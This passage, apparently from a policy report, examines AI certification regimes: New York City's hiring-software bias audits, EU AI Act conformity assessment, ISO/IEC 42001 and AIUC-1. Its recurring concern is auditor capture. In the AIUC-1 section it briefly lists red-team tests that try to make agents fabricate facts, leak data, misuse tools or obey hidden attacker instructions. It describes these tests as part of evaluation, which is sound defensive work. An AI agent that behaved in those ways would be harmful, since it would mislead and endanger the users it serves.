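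The finding on credit ratings depends on a different kind of check: defaults eventually show which companies were risky, without anyone repeating the agency's analysis. Some AI failures can be checked in a similar way. If the bank records every borrower whom Tessel's program misinforms, researchers can later compare certified programs with uncertified ones. They can't do this for harms that are rare or that nobody traces back to the program.

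Certifiers face pressure to be lenient even when nobody repeats their assessments. Nobody was repeating the emissions tests or factory audits, yet drivers avoided strict stations and auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid. If anything, the pressure should have more effect where the requirements are vague. In New York, competition had almost no effect on the cars that were hardest to pass dishonestly, and an auditor has far more discretion in deciding whether a program is "fair" than a mechanic has in testing one of those cars.

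## New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias every year. The employer chooses and pays the auditor. The law doesn't require the software to pass, whereas New York State's emissions testers pass or fail each car. The city enacted the law in December 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial AI systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024).

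### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion, but only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, considers this test met only when the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

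Suppose a bank and a hospital in New York rent the same program for ranking applicants. The bank gives the ranking 60% of the weight in its decisions, while the hospital gives it 30% and interviews 40%. Only the bank needs an audit, even if the program treats both employers' applicants identically.

The auditor calculates how often the program selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group to get its impact ratio. If the program selects 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 200 of 1,000 Black applicants, the rates are 30% and 20%, and the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.67. For a program that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of a selection rate.

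Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the bank can publish its 0.67 and keep using the program, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Low ratios can also arise by chance. If a program selects 30% of applicants from every group on average, a group of 20 applicants still has a 24% chance of a ratio below 0.8. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) therefore allows auditors to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Auditors must also state how many people they left out because their race or sex was unknown.

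The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor must be independent. According to JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date*, the auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the software, and can't have an employment relationship with the employer or a significant financial interest in the software's use. The audit fee doesn't count as such an interest. The auditor also doesn't need accreditation, so these rules are looser than those for an accredited ISO certifier.

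### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for audits as job seekers might, spending up to half an hour on each employer's web pages. The researchers then emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and 11 employers had posted both. The sample came largely from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ among other employers.

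A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such software, or may have decided that the software doesn't influence its decisions enough to be covered. It may also have ignored the law, or paid for an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

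Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, break that rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Another employer posted a report with ratios below 0.8 and removed it before the students began their search.

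Hiding a bad audit can cost less than publishing it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year. Suppose that publishing a ratio of 0.67 would raise the bank's chance of losing a $2 million discrimination case by 10 percentage points, an expected cost of $200,000. Hiding the audit would then save the bank money on average unless its chance of getting the maximum fine were above 37%. When Wright and colleagues published their study, they knew of no complaints to DCWP and no fines.

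### What the published audits are worth

A later search found more audits and worse results. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every report they could find up to November 2024. The 44 reports contained 116 audits by 11 auditors, and 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

This is less contradictory than it seems, because a single audit can contain many ratios. If each ratio had the 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8 that the Cornell figures imply, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 38% chance of containing at least one below 0.8. Still, this does show that auditors were willing to report unfavourable numbers and that some employers were willing to post them.

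The audits' numbers are often unreliable because data on applicants' race or sex is missing. In 83% of the audits it was missing for some applicants, and in a few, for most. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if everyone of unknown race or sex belonged to whichever group was being measured, though they considered that unlikely. If those applicants resembled the ones whose race and sex were known, the figure was 28%.

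About one report in six used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the law allows when there are too few records. Some of these audits used scores from a random number generator. Random scores make nearly any program look fair, because they don't reflect how the program treats people.

Audits of real applicants can mislead too. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so the bank might post an audit based mostly on other companies' applicants. The median is also a poor guide to decisions that depend on the highest scores. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.92. But if the bank interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, women get interviews at 0.43 times the rate of men.

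Some companies nevertheless presented the audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of bias. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool, but that doesn't prove it was lenient, since its clients could have chosen not to publish failed audits.

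### What auditors said about their clients

The companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), is based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Auditors often had trouble getting data. The law puts the duty on the employer, but the vendor that built the software often holds the records. Vendors worried about exposing details of their products or other sensitive data, and non-disclosure agreements sometimes blocked access. One auditor described having to be aggressive with a vendor to get the necessary data.

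The auditors also had a lot of freedom to choose which records to use. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an audit can leave out certain periods as long as it discloses the choice. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules forbid. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women.

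Clients were even freer to decide whether to have an audit at all. Several auditors complained that the definition of covered software was too open to interpretation, and interviewees who knew how the law was drafted blamed this on lobbying by vendors and large employers. Many auditors first had to persuade clients that an audit was worth the money.

The auditors disagreed about what their job was. Some prepared clients for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on reducing bias, and some certified that another firm had done an audit properly. A few did more than one of these. Some saw no conflict between auditing and advising, while others thought an auditor should never give advice and so refused to call themselves auditors. Many had worked with their clients before. Some employers had one of their own departments do the audit, on the grounds that it was independent of the department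 using the software.

Two interviewees said that helping clients prepare for audits and for other AI laws was more lucrative than the audits themselves. A firm that hopes to sell such help has an extra reason to keep its audit client happy. Accredited ISO certifiers may not sell consultancy, which removes much of this temptation, but Local Law 144 has no clear equivalent to that ban.

### One problem or seventeen

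In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases, DLA Piper reports. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these cases concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits.

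This was in effect a back-check of the regulator, and the gap is large. But nobody has established that the 17 were violations, and they can't be used to estimate how many employers break the law. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the comparison leaves out every company that had not published one.

The review also found one reason DCWP received so few complaints. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's information line to complain about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. But even a working hotline would miss most violations, because a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether a program made the decision or whether the law covers it.

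DCWP's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council in June 2025 that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The city's technology office could have helped, but the Comptroller found that DCWP hadn't consulted it when deciding whether companies had complied.

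DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better, review audits more closely and use the technology office more. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 suspected cases. Those refusals leave the largest gap in place, because an employer that posts no audit is unlikely to attract a complaint.

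City oversight shows signs of change. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive DCWP with more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, though it is describing the agency's work in general. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still warned employers not to mistake quiet enforcement of Local Law 144 for low risk.

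### Too little at stake for capture

Local Law 144 has led to some certificate shopping, but employers mostly don't need to look for a lenient auditor. They can get a favourable result by deciding that their software isn't covered, choosing which data to use, or not publishing a bad audit. There is little sign that employers change auditors to get a better result. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from both 2023 and 2024 for 13 tools and employers, and almost all had kept the same auditor.

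Some of the audits look like marketing labels, particularly those based on random scores. Vendors have no duty to publish audits, yet five of the 19 that Groves and colleagues initially found came from vendors, which suggests that vendors saw commercial value in them. Nobody has shown that the audits won customers. There is even less evidence that they provide real assurance. A few employers may have stopped using the software in New York, and some auditors said their clients had begun to think more carefully about AI, but no study has compared discrimination at audited and unaudited employers, or before and after an audit.

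Capture is hard to find here, and one plausible reason is that clients had little to gain from it. A driver whose car fails inspection loses time and money, but a reported ratio of 0.67 does little harm to the bank if it can keep the report private. In the earlier reputation model, the client would offer only a small b for a false result. The many published ratios below 0.8 fit this explanation, as do the clients who paid for audits and hid them.

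Weak demand doesn't make auditors independent, however. The 44 reports came from 11 auditors, an average of four each, so a typical client could supply a quarter of an auditor's income from this work. If a false result had a 5% chance of being discovered, a client that important could obtain one by threatening to leave. Auditors were probably easy to pressure, but most clients didn't need to pressure them.

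That could change if DCWP starts to force employers to publish their audit results, or if another government copies the law and adds a minimum impact ratio of 0.8. Employers could no longer hide a bad result, and would have more reason to press the auditor about which applicants to count. Impact ratios are easy to recalculate, so the most useful back-check would use the employer's complete records to find out whether the auditor had left anyone out.

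## Third-party assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, covering risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must establish that it meets these requirements before selling it. Some providers will need a notified body, the kind of certifier that approves hip implants, but most will check their own systems. A bank that uses software to rank job applicants may need an outside audit in New York but not in the EU, although the EU will regulate the software more heavily.

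### Who assesses what

A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs a third-party assessment under certain EU product laws. Article 43 determines who assesses a high-risk system.

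| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring or credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in a product that needs a notified body under product law | A notified body, as part of the product's assessment |
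| AI in a product whose maker may skip the notified body by following standards | The maker, but only if it has also followed standards that cover all the AI requirements |

These biometric systems identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public body replaces the private assessor. The market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules for AI products already on sale, then acts as the notified body (Zenner, 2024).

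Tessel's loan program answers questions but doesn't decide who gets a loan, so it probably wouldn't be high-risk, and Tessel wouldn't need to assess it under Article 43.

Harmonised standards affect three of the five rows. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence otherwise. More complete standards will therefore mean fewer outside assessments. This makes some sense, because a detailed standard leaves less to the provider's judgement, but a provider can still run the required tests badly or misreport the results.

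### A hiring program

Suppose Tessel develops a program that ranks job applicants. Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that don't materially influence decisions, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, however, and a program that ranks applicants will almost always do so. Tessel therefore follows the "internal control" procedure in Annex VI:

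1. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, which covers matters such as testing, data management and the reporting of serious incidents.
2. It uses its technical documentation to check the program against the Act's requirements.
3. It checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the program after sale match the documentation.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the program in an EU database.

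Nobody outside Tessel has to read the technical documentation unless an authority asks for it. Tessel also has to decide what counts as adequate accuracy until the relevant standards are available. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published recommendations for the meantime, but they aren't binding.

Tessel must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the program. Otherwise, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) points out, internal control requires only a one-time check of the quality management system, without the return visits a notified body would make. The procedure also doesn't require Tessel to publish test results, whereas New York's audits, though often unreliable, give outsiders some numbers to examine.

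### A program that reads X-rays

Suppose Tessel also develops a program that looks for tumours in X-rays. Under EU law this is a medical device, and a notified body will normally have to assess it. The program is therefore high-risk under the AI Act too, and a single procedure covers both laws.

The notified body examines the clinical evidence, as it would for any comparable device, and checks the program against the AI Act's requirements. It can inspect the training data, ask for more tests or run its own. If no other check is enough to decide whether the program complies, it can ask for access to the trained model. If the training data doesn't meet the requirements, Tessel has to retrain the program before applying again. If the program passes, Tessel gets its certificate and puts the notified body's number next to the CE marking. The body then carries out periodic audits and may test the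 program again.

The law has only recently required this whole procedure. Jacobs and colleagues found that under the original Act, some products could pass without an audit of how the provider ran its work. The Commission's first draft of the amendments would have allowed the opposite in some cases, an audit of the organisation without a test of the AI system. Jacobs and colleagues argued that both the audit and the test were necessary, because a single inspection can't predict the behaviour of a system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque. The final amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), require both.

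Another gap remains. Most custom-made medical devices don't need a third-party assessment, so the Act doesn't classify the AI in them as high-risk, even if a wrong answer could kill the patient.

### The rules for notified bodies

*Article 31*, published on the Commission's website by the AI Act Service Desk, contains the main rules on the independence and competence of notified bodies. A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or sell consultancy that could compromise their judgement. The body must always have enough staff with experience of the relevant kinds of AI and data. It also needs liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability.

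Each notified body can assess only some kinds of system, and the 2026 amendments added a list of codes for the products and technologies a body is competent to assess. Tessel's X-ray program would need a body with the codes for medical devices and for machine learning on images. Generative AI has its own code, and AI agents fall under a code for emerging technologies. These codes should make it harder for a body to use an old approval to assess a technology its staff don't understand.

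Under Article 33, a notified body can subcontract work or give it to a subsidiary only if the provider agrees. The subcontractor must meet the same requirements as the notified body, which stays fully responsible for the work. The notified body must also publish a list of its subsidiaries. But Article 33 doesn't clearly stop a subsidiary from both auditing a client and managing the commercial relationship, as TÜV's French subsidiary did at PIP.

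Certificates last up to five years for AI in products and four for Annex III systems. The notified body must suspend or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider doesn't correct it in time. If the notified body fails to meet its obligations, the national authority that approved it can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. The Commission can step in if the national authority fails to act. When a body loses its designation, its sound certificates can stay valid for nine months if the authorities see no risk and another body takes responsibility for the systems. This protects providers that did nothing wrong, but only if another body has the capacity to take on their systems.

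The Act regulates notified bodies' finances much less closely. They must reduce their fees for small providers, but they don't have to publish their prices, and the Act doesn't limit how much income they can get from one client. The EU's general template for product laws forbids paying assessors according to the number or results of their assessments, but Article 31 of the Act omits this ban.

Article 43 lets the provider choose any notified body designated for its kind of system, and the provider pays. For the X-ray program, medical-device law adds unannounced visits, rotation of lead auditors and published fees. Biometric systems have no such product law, and the AI Act doesn't add these safeguards for them.

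The Act does more to prevent certificate shopping. A provider must declare that it hasn't applied to another body at the same time, and Article 45 requires notified bodies to tell one another about refusals. If one body refused Tessel, the next should know. But as with medical devices, Tessel could still approach several bodies informally before applying to any.

Providers of some systems will no longer choose their assessor. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If one of these systems needs a third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. The provider still pays that body directly. This will mostly affect biometric systems, because the other Annex III uses don't need a notified body,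 and the AI Office doesn't supervise most AI in regulated products.

If the Commission assigns the assessor, a provider can't threaten to take its business elsewhere, and the Commission can immediately take work away from a body that does it badly. This arrangement resembles the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat, but it lacks the back-checks that made false reports risky there.

### The position in late 2026

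The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The stated reasons were delays in standards and in national preparations.

Systems already on sale when the rules start are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. If Tessel lawfully sells one copy of its X-ray program in July 2028, it can keep selling that version without an AI Act assessment, though it still needs its medical-device certificate. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early and put off major improvements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

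Before a country can designate notified bodies, it needs a notifying authority to vet them. The deadline for appointing one was August 2025. By 17 June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had appointed both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act. They were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Twelve more had made partial progress, and six, including Austria and Belgium, had appointed neither. Germany moved closer in July, when its upper house cleared a law that makes the Federal Network Agency mainly responsible for AI supervision. The vote was reported in *KI-MIG* (2026) by TÜV-Verband, which represents the country's TÜV certifiers.

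Springlex's *Article 30 Notification procedure* requires a notifying authority to tell the Commission and the other member states about each body it approves, including which systems the body can assess and evidence of its competence. The body can start work only if nobody objects within two weeks, or two months if it has no accreditation certificate. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 35 AI Act Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies* requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies and what each may assess.

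Providers should rely on that list, because vendors contradict one another about who is notified. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog*, for example, reported that the German certifier DEKRA was the first body accredited to audit high-risk biometric systems. Accreditation is good evidence of competence, but it doesn't allow a body to issue certificates under the Act.

CEN and CENELEC have also been late with the standards, missing deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management for AI providers and appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it a significant milestone. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard began to give a presumption of conformity on 14 October, when the Commission's decision to list it took effect. A certificate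 for ISO/IEC 42001 gives no such presumption. The other European standards were still in development in October 2026.

EN 18286 would help Tessel with the first step of its self-assessment, but it doesn't set limits for a program's errors or bias. A biometric provider also can't assess itself on the basis of this standard alone, because Article 43 requires standards that cover requirements for the system itself, such as accuracy and human oversight. If those standards aren't ready by December 2027 and the Commission hasn't issued its own specifications instead, a notified body will have to assess every new biometric system on the list.

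### Private assessors under contract

Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have criticised the Act for giving assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. Article 31 doesn't remove this client-pays problem. Its ban on consultancy removes one source of income from clients, but the bodies still earn the assessment fee and hope to be hired again.

Defenders of the system rely heavily on accreditation. Jacobs and colleagues examined the standards for accrediting notified bodies and concluded that they suit AI well, because they generally require assessors to understand both the product and the organisation behind it. All four work for Germany's accreditation body, so they have a professional interest in the answer, though they also criticised other parts of the Act.

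Their evidence does more to address concerns about incompetence than concerns about capture. An accreditor can establish that assessors know how to test a model, but it will have more trouble telling whether they went easy on an important client, particularly if it watches only one assessment a year, as the United Kingdom's accreditor normally does. New York's emissions testers were lenient despite licensing and inspections.

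The threat of punishment is another defence against capture. A notified body that breaks the rules risks losing its designation, and the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An AI scandal could also damage a large certification group's business in lifts and boilers, which gives the group more reason to be strict than a small auditor that depends on a few clients. But the manager of the group's new AI team may also have only a few clients, and she may care more about keeping them than about the group's reputation.

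Public assessors would avoid dependence on fees, but they also need expertise, which New York City's enforcement agency lacked. In the EU, the market surveillance authority that approves a police system also has to deal with it if it goes wrong, which may mean admitting its own mistake. On balance, private assessment is defensible if somebody repeats a sample of the work. The Act lets authorities demand documents and investigate, but it doesn't require them to recheck assessments routinely.

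### Queues, then leniency?

The medical-device reforms left manufacturers waiting more than a year for certificates, and AI providers could face similar delays. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* (2025) reported certifiers' warnings that late national authorities would delay them. Team-NB, an association of medical-device notified bodies, said in May 2026 that designation might not start until early 2027. It predicted bottlenecks and a "failed implementation" for medical AI. Its members would benefit from an easier route to designation, but the dates support their concern.

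Suppose 1,000 AI medical devices need an assessment, and notified bodies can handle 400 a year from January 2028. They would finish about 230 by the August deadline, and the last provider would wait until mid-2030. Notified bodies could raise their prices without losing clients, but they could also be stricter without losing them.

Regulation 2026/1744 is meant to prevent this. Bodies that already assess products can use a single application for their AI designation where the product law provides for one. They can also assess AI in those products before being designated under the AI Act, if an authority has already checked their independence and competence against the relevant parts of Article 31. They must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028.

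This temporary permission may end too soon. According to a recital in the law's explanatory introduction, it lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the rules for products apply. The article sets a deadline for applying but doesn't make clear whether the permission then expires. If it does, any body still waiting for designation would have to stop just as demand peaked.

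Designating bodies quickly is the obvious way to avoid queues, but it risks letting careless ones through. As with medical devices, a country has little to lose by approving a careless body, and providers that want an easy assessment would need only a few such bodies. The new notifying authorities also have little experience of judging AI assessors, and other countries may have only two weeks to object to a designation.

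Leniency could also follow a period of queues. Notified bodies might hire assessors for the rush in 2028, then have too little work for them by 2030. With salaries still to pay, the bodies might be lenient to keep clients, who could once again threaten to leave.

For medical AI, queues look like the greater danger until at least 2028. I worry less about queues for biometric systems, since there are probably far fewer of these systems.

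Leniency is the more serious risk for biometric systems. Once the missing standards are published, a biometric provider that follows them can assess itself instead of hiring a notified body. This gives it even more bargaining power than if it could only switch certifiers. Certifiers that foresee this may also decide not to build biometric teams.

Outsiders could distinguish scarcity from competition on leniency if notified bodies published their waiting times, refusal rates and hours spent per assessment. A long queue with a normal refusal rate would suggest scarcity. Short waits, falling hours and almost no refusals would suggest competition on leniency, though better applications could produce some of the same figures. Notified bodies already have to report refusals to one another and to their authorities, so publishing totals would take little extra work.

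### No certifier to capture

Certifier capture can't affect Tessel's hiring program, because no certifier assesses it. The same is true of nearly every Annex III use outside biometrics. Self-assessment also saves Tessel the certifier's fee and the wait for an assessment, and its engineers know the program better than an outside auditor would.

But Tessel has a stronger interest in a favourable result than any notified body it could hire, because if the program fails the assessment, Tessel loses the product and the notified body loses only one client. Tessel's declaration is therefore weak evidence of quality unless something else deters it from making a false one.

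Fines are meant to deter false declarations, but they may be too small. Suppose Tessel has a turnover of €20 million. For a company of its size, the maximum fine for breaking the main provider rules is 3% of turnover, or €600,000. If a false declaration has a 5% chance of leading to that fine, the expected cost is €30,000, and proper bias testing could easily cost more. Lawsuits and lost customers would add to the deterrent, and Jacobs and colleagues stress that a CE marking doesn't protect a provider from product liability. But a rejected applicant who never learns why she was rejected is unlikely to sue.

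Providers can also avoid the requirements by deciding that their system isn't high-risk, much as New York employers can decide that their software falls outside the city's law. Unlike New York, the EU requires a provider that claims this exemption, under Article 6(3), to document its reasons and register the system, so authorities can at least see who has claimed it. The 2026 amendments weakened this check by removing the summary of the provider's reasons from the register, though authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

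A bank buying AI in Europe could easily misread the CE marking. Tessel's hiring program and its X-ray program would both carry the marking, but only the X-ray program would have a notified body's number beside it. Without that number, the marking means only that Tessel itself declares the program compliant, so the bank should ask to see the tests.

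## ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 and other commercial AI certificates

A bank that wants more than Tessel's own declaration can ask for a voluntary certificate. The two most prominent ones for AI answer different questions. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns how a company manages its AI, and an AIUC-1 certificate concerns how a particular AI agent behaves. (An agent takes actions, such as changing a customer's payment date, as well as answering questions.)

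### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. According to CEPA, a think tank, the standard requires a company to assign responsibility for its AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. If Tessel applied for certification, the auditor might ask who can take the loan program offline, then look at what happened after a borrower complained about a wrong interest rate. Tessel would also have to write a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it uses and defines the certificate's scope.

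The auditor judges the management system, so she can confirm that Tessel tests its program every month without asking the program any questions herself. OpenAI and Anthropic both hold the certificate, but CEPA notes that it doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude. It also doesn't show that a company obeys the law. According to NABCB's checklist, a management-system audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

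The auditor must determine whether the company has achieved its objectives for managing AI. But the company chooses those objectives, so it can make them easy to meet, as with ISO 9001.

ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published for certifiers of AI management systems, requires them to ask before an audit whether the client will withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. A certifier that insists on access may lose the client, so this decision tests its independence.

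The bank may never learn what Tessel withheld. Under ISO/IEC 42006, every certificate must also include the version of the statement of applicability and a notice that the certificate doesn't authorise the company to label its products. The bank couldn't learn from either that the auditor hadn't seen the source code.

### Who may audit AI management

ISO/IEC 42006 requires each auditor to have worked for at least four years in information technology or data protection, and at least one year with AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of training and recent experience auditing management systems. The audit team must be able to trace a serious incident to the part of the management system that failed. The certifier can't outsource the work and must calculate the length of the audit by a set method.

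An auditor with a year of AI experience can probably check that Tessel tested for bias, but perhaps can't judge whether the test was any good. The rules for team leaders are also looser during a transition period of up to two years after 2025, when they can count three information security audits in place of three AI management audits. Someone has to lead the first audits under a new standard, but a bank can't assume that the person who led Tessel's had done an AI management audit before.

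The first accredited certifier in the United States was Schellman, an audit firm, according to its own press release (Schellman, 2026). In the United Kingdom, UKAS ran a pilot in which seven certifiers came close to accreditation and 12 more were pursuing it. BSI, the British Standards Institution, was the first to be accredited. BSI (2025) announced this on 17 November 2025, but CEPA dates the accreditation to January 2026, when BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) also reported it. A second certifier, ISOQAR, had gained accreditation by March, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026).

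BSI warned of a "wild west" of unchecked or unaccredited providers. It gave no figures, and it benefits from the warning because it sells accredited certificates. But the danger is real, because companies can legally buy unaccredited certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, as they can for ISO 9001. Accreditation won't stop companies from shopping for a lenient certifier. If all 19 certifiers in the UKAS pilot succeed, Tessel will be able to choose among them, and the bank will have little idea which are strict.

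### AIUC-1 and its tests

AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them. Schellman reports that AIUC's founders came from Anthropic and that AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the non-profit research organisation MITRE. A consortium of more than 60 security leaders from large companies also took part. Such companies buy AI agents, so they have a reason to want demanding criteria.

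The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. After the client has chosen which agents to certify, the assessment takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026):

1. AIUC reviews the client's policies, documents and safeguards to find gaps.
2. AIUC works with the client to close them, which can include changes to the agent itself.
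3. AIUC tests the agent. It might try to make the agent invent facts, leak data, misuse its tools or obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document.
4. An outside auditor, such as Schellman, examines the evidence against the standard.

AIUC then issues the certificate. It repeats the technical tests every quarter and the audit every year. If Tessel updates its agent weekly, it will release about 13 versions between tests, compared with about 52 between yearly ISO visits. But the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises customers to ask for the latest quarterly results as well.

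The number of tests varies. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 for its platform aIQ Capture, while AINews' *ElevenLabs introduces AI agent insurance for enterprise voice AI deployment* gives more than 5,000 simulations for certification. If the tests are a random sample of the attacks an agent will face, and it passes all of them, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 300 after 900 tests, or 1 in 1,700 after 5,000. For an agent that faces 10,000 attacks a year, those rates mean up to about 33 failures and six failures respectively. Real attackers also invent new methods, so the actual failure rate could be higher in both cases.

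Even so, this is much closer to what the bank wants to know than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit is, because someone outside Tessel has tried to make the agent fail. A second assessor could also check the test results on a saved copy of the agent.

### One company with many jobs

AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. Zeltser, a security executive, calls the incentives this creates the most consequential structural question about AIUC-1, and cites Zack Korman's argument that there are conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC has even more roles than the organisation behind the Danish labelling programme that worried Cihon and colleagues, although AIUC leaves part of the audit to others.

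The second step of the assessment is the most worrying because AIUC helps the client fix its agent and then tests the result, so a bad result would partly reflect on AIUC's own help. For this reason, ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers of AI management systems to recommend specific solutions to their clients. But that help is also the most likely way for AIUC-1 to make agents safer. An independent tester would report that Tessel's agent leaks data and leave Tessel to work out why. One solution would be for AIUC to keep helping clients while an independent laboratory repeats a sample of its tests.

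The outside auditor is a partial safeguard. Schellman says it only assesses clients and doesn't advise them. But AIUC decides which firms can audit against AIUC-1, so an auditor that found fault with AIUC's own testing would be criticising the company that accredits it. UKAS has no such stake in the test results of the certifiers it accredits, though they do pay it fees.

### Would an insurer pass a bad agent?

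AIUC responds to these worries mainly by arguing that it would lose money if it certified bad agents. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC compares its testing to car crash tests, which insurers developed and which independent bodies, not Toyota, carry out. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with an AIUC founder and a Schellman manager, argues that insurance through Lloyd's of London gives the tester "skin in the game". The crash-test comparison is slightly too favorable to AIUC, because car insurers sell policies to drivers, whereas AIUC's clients are the companies whose agents it tests.

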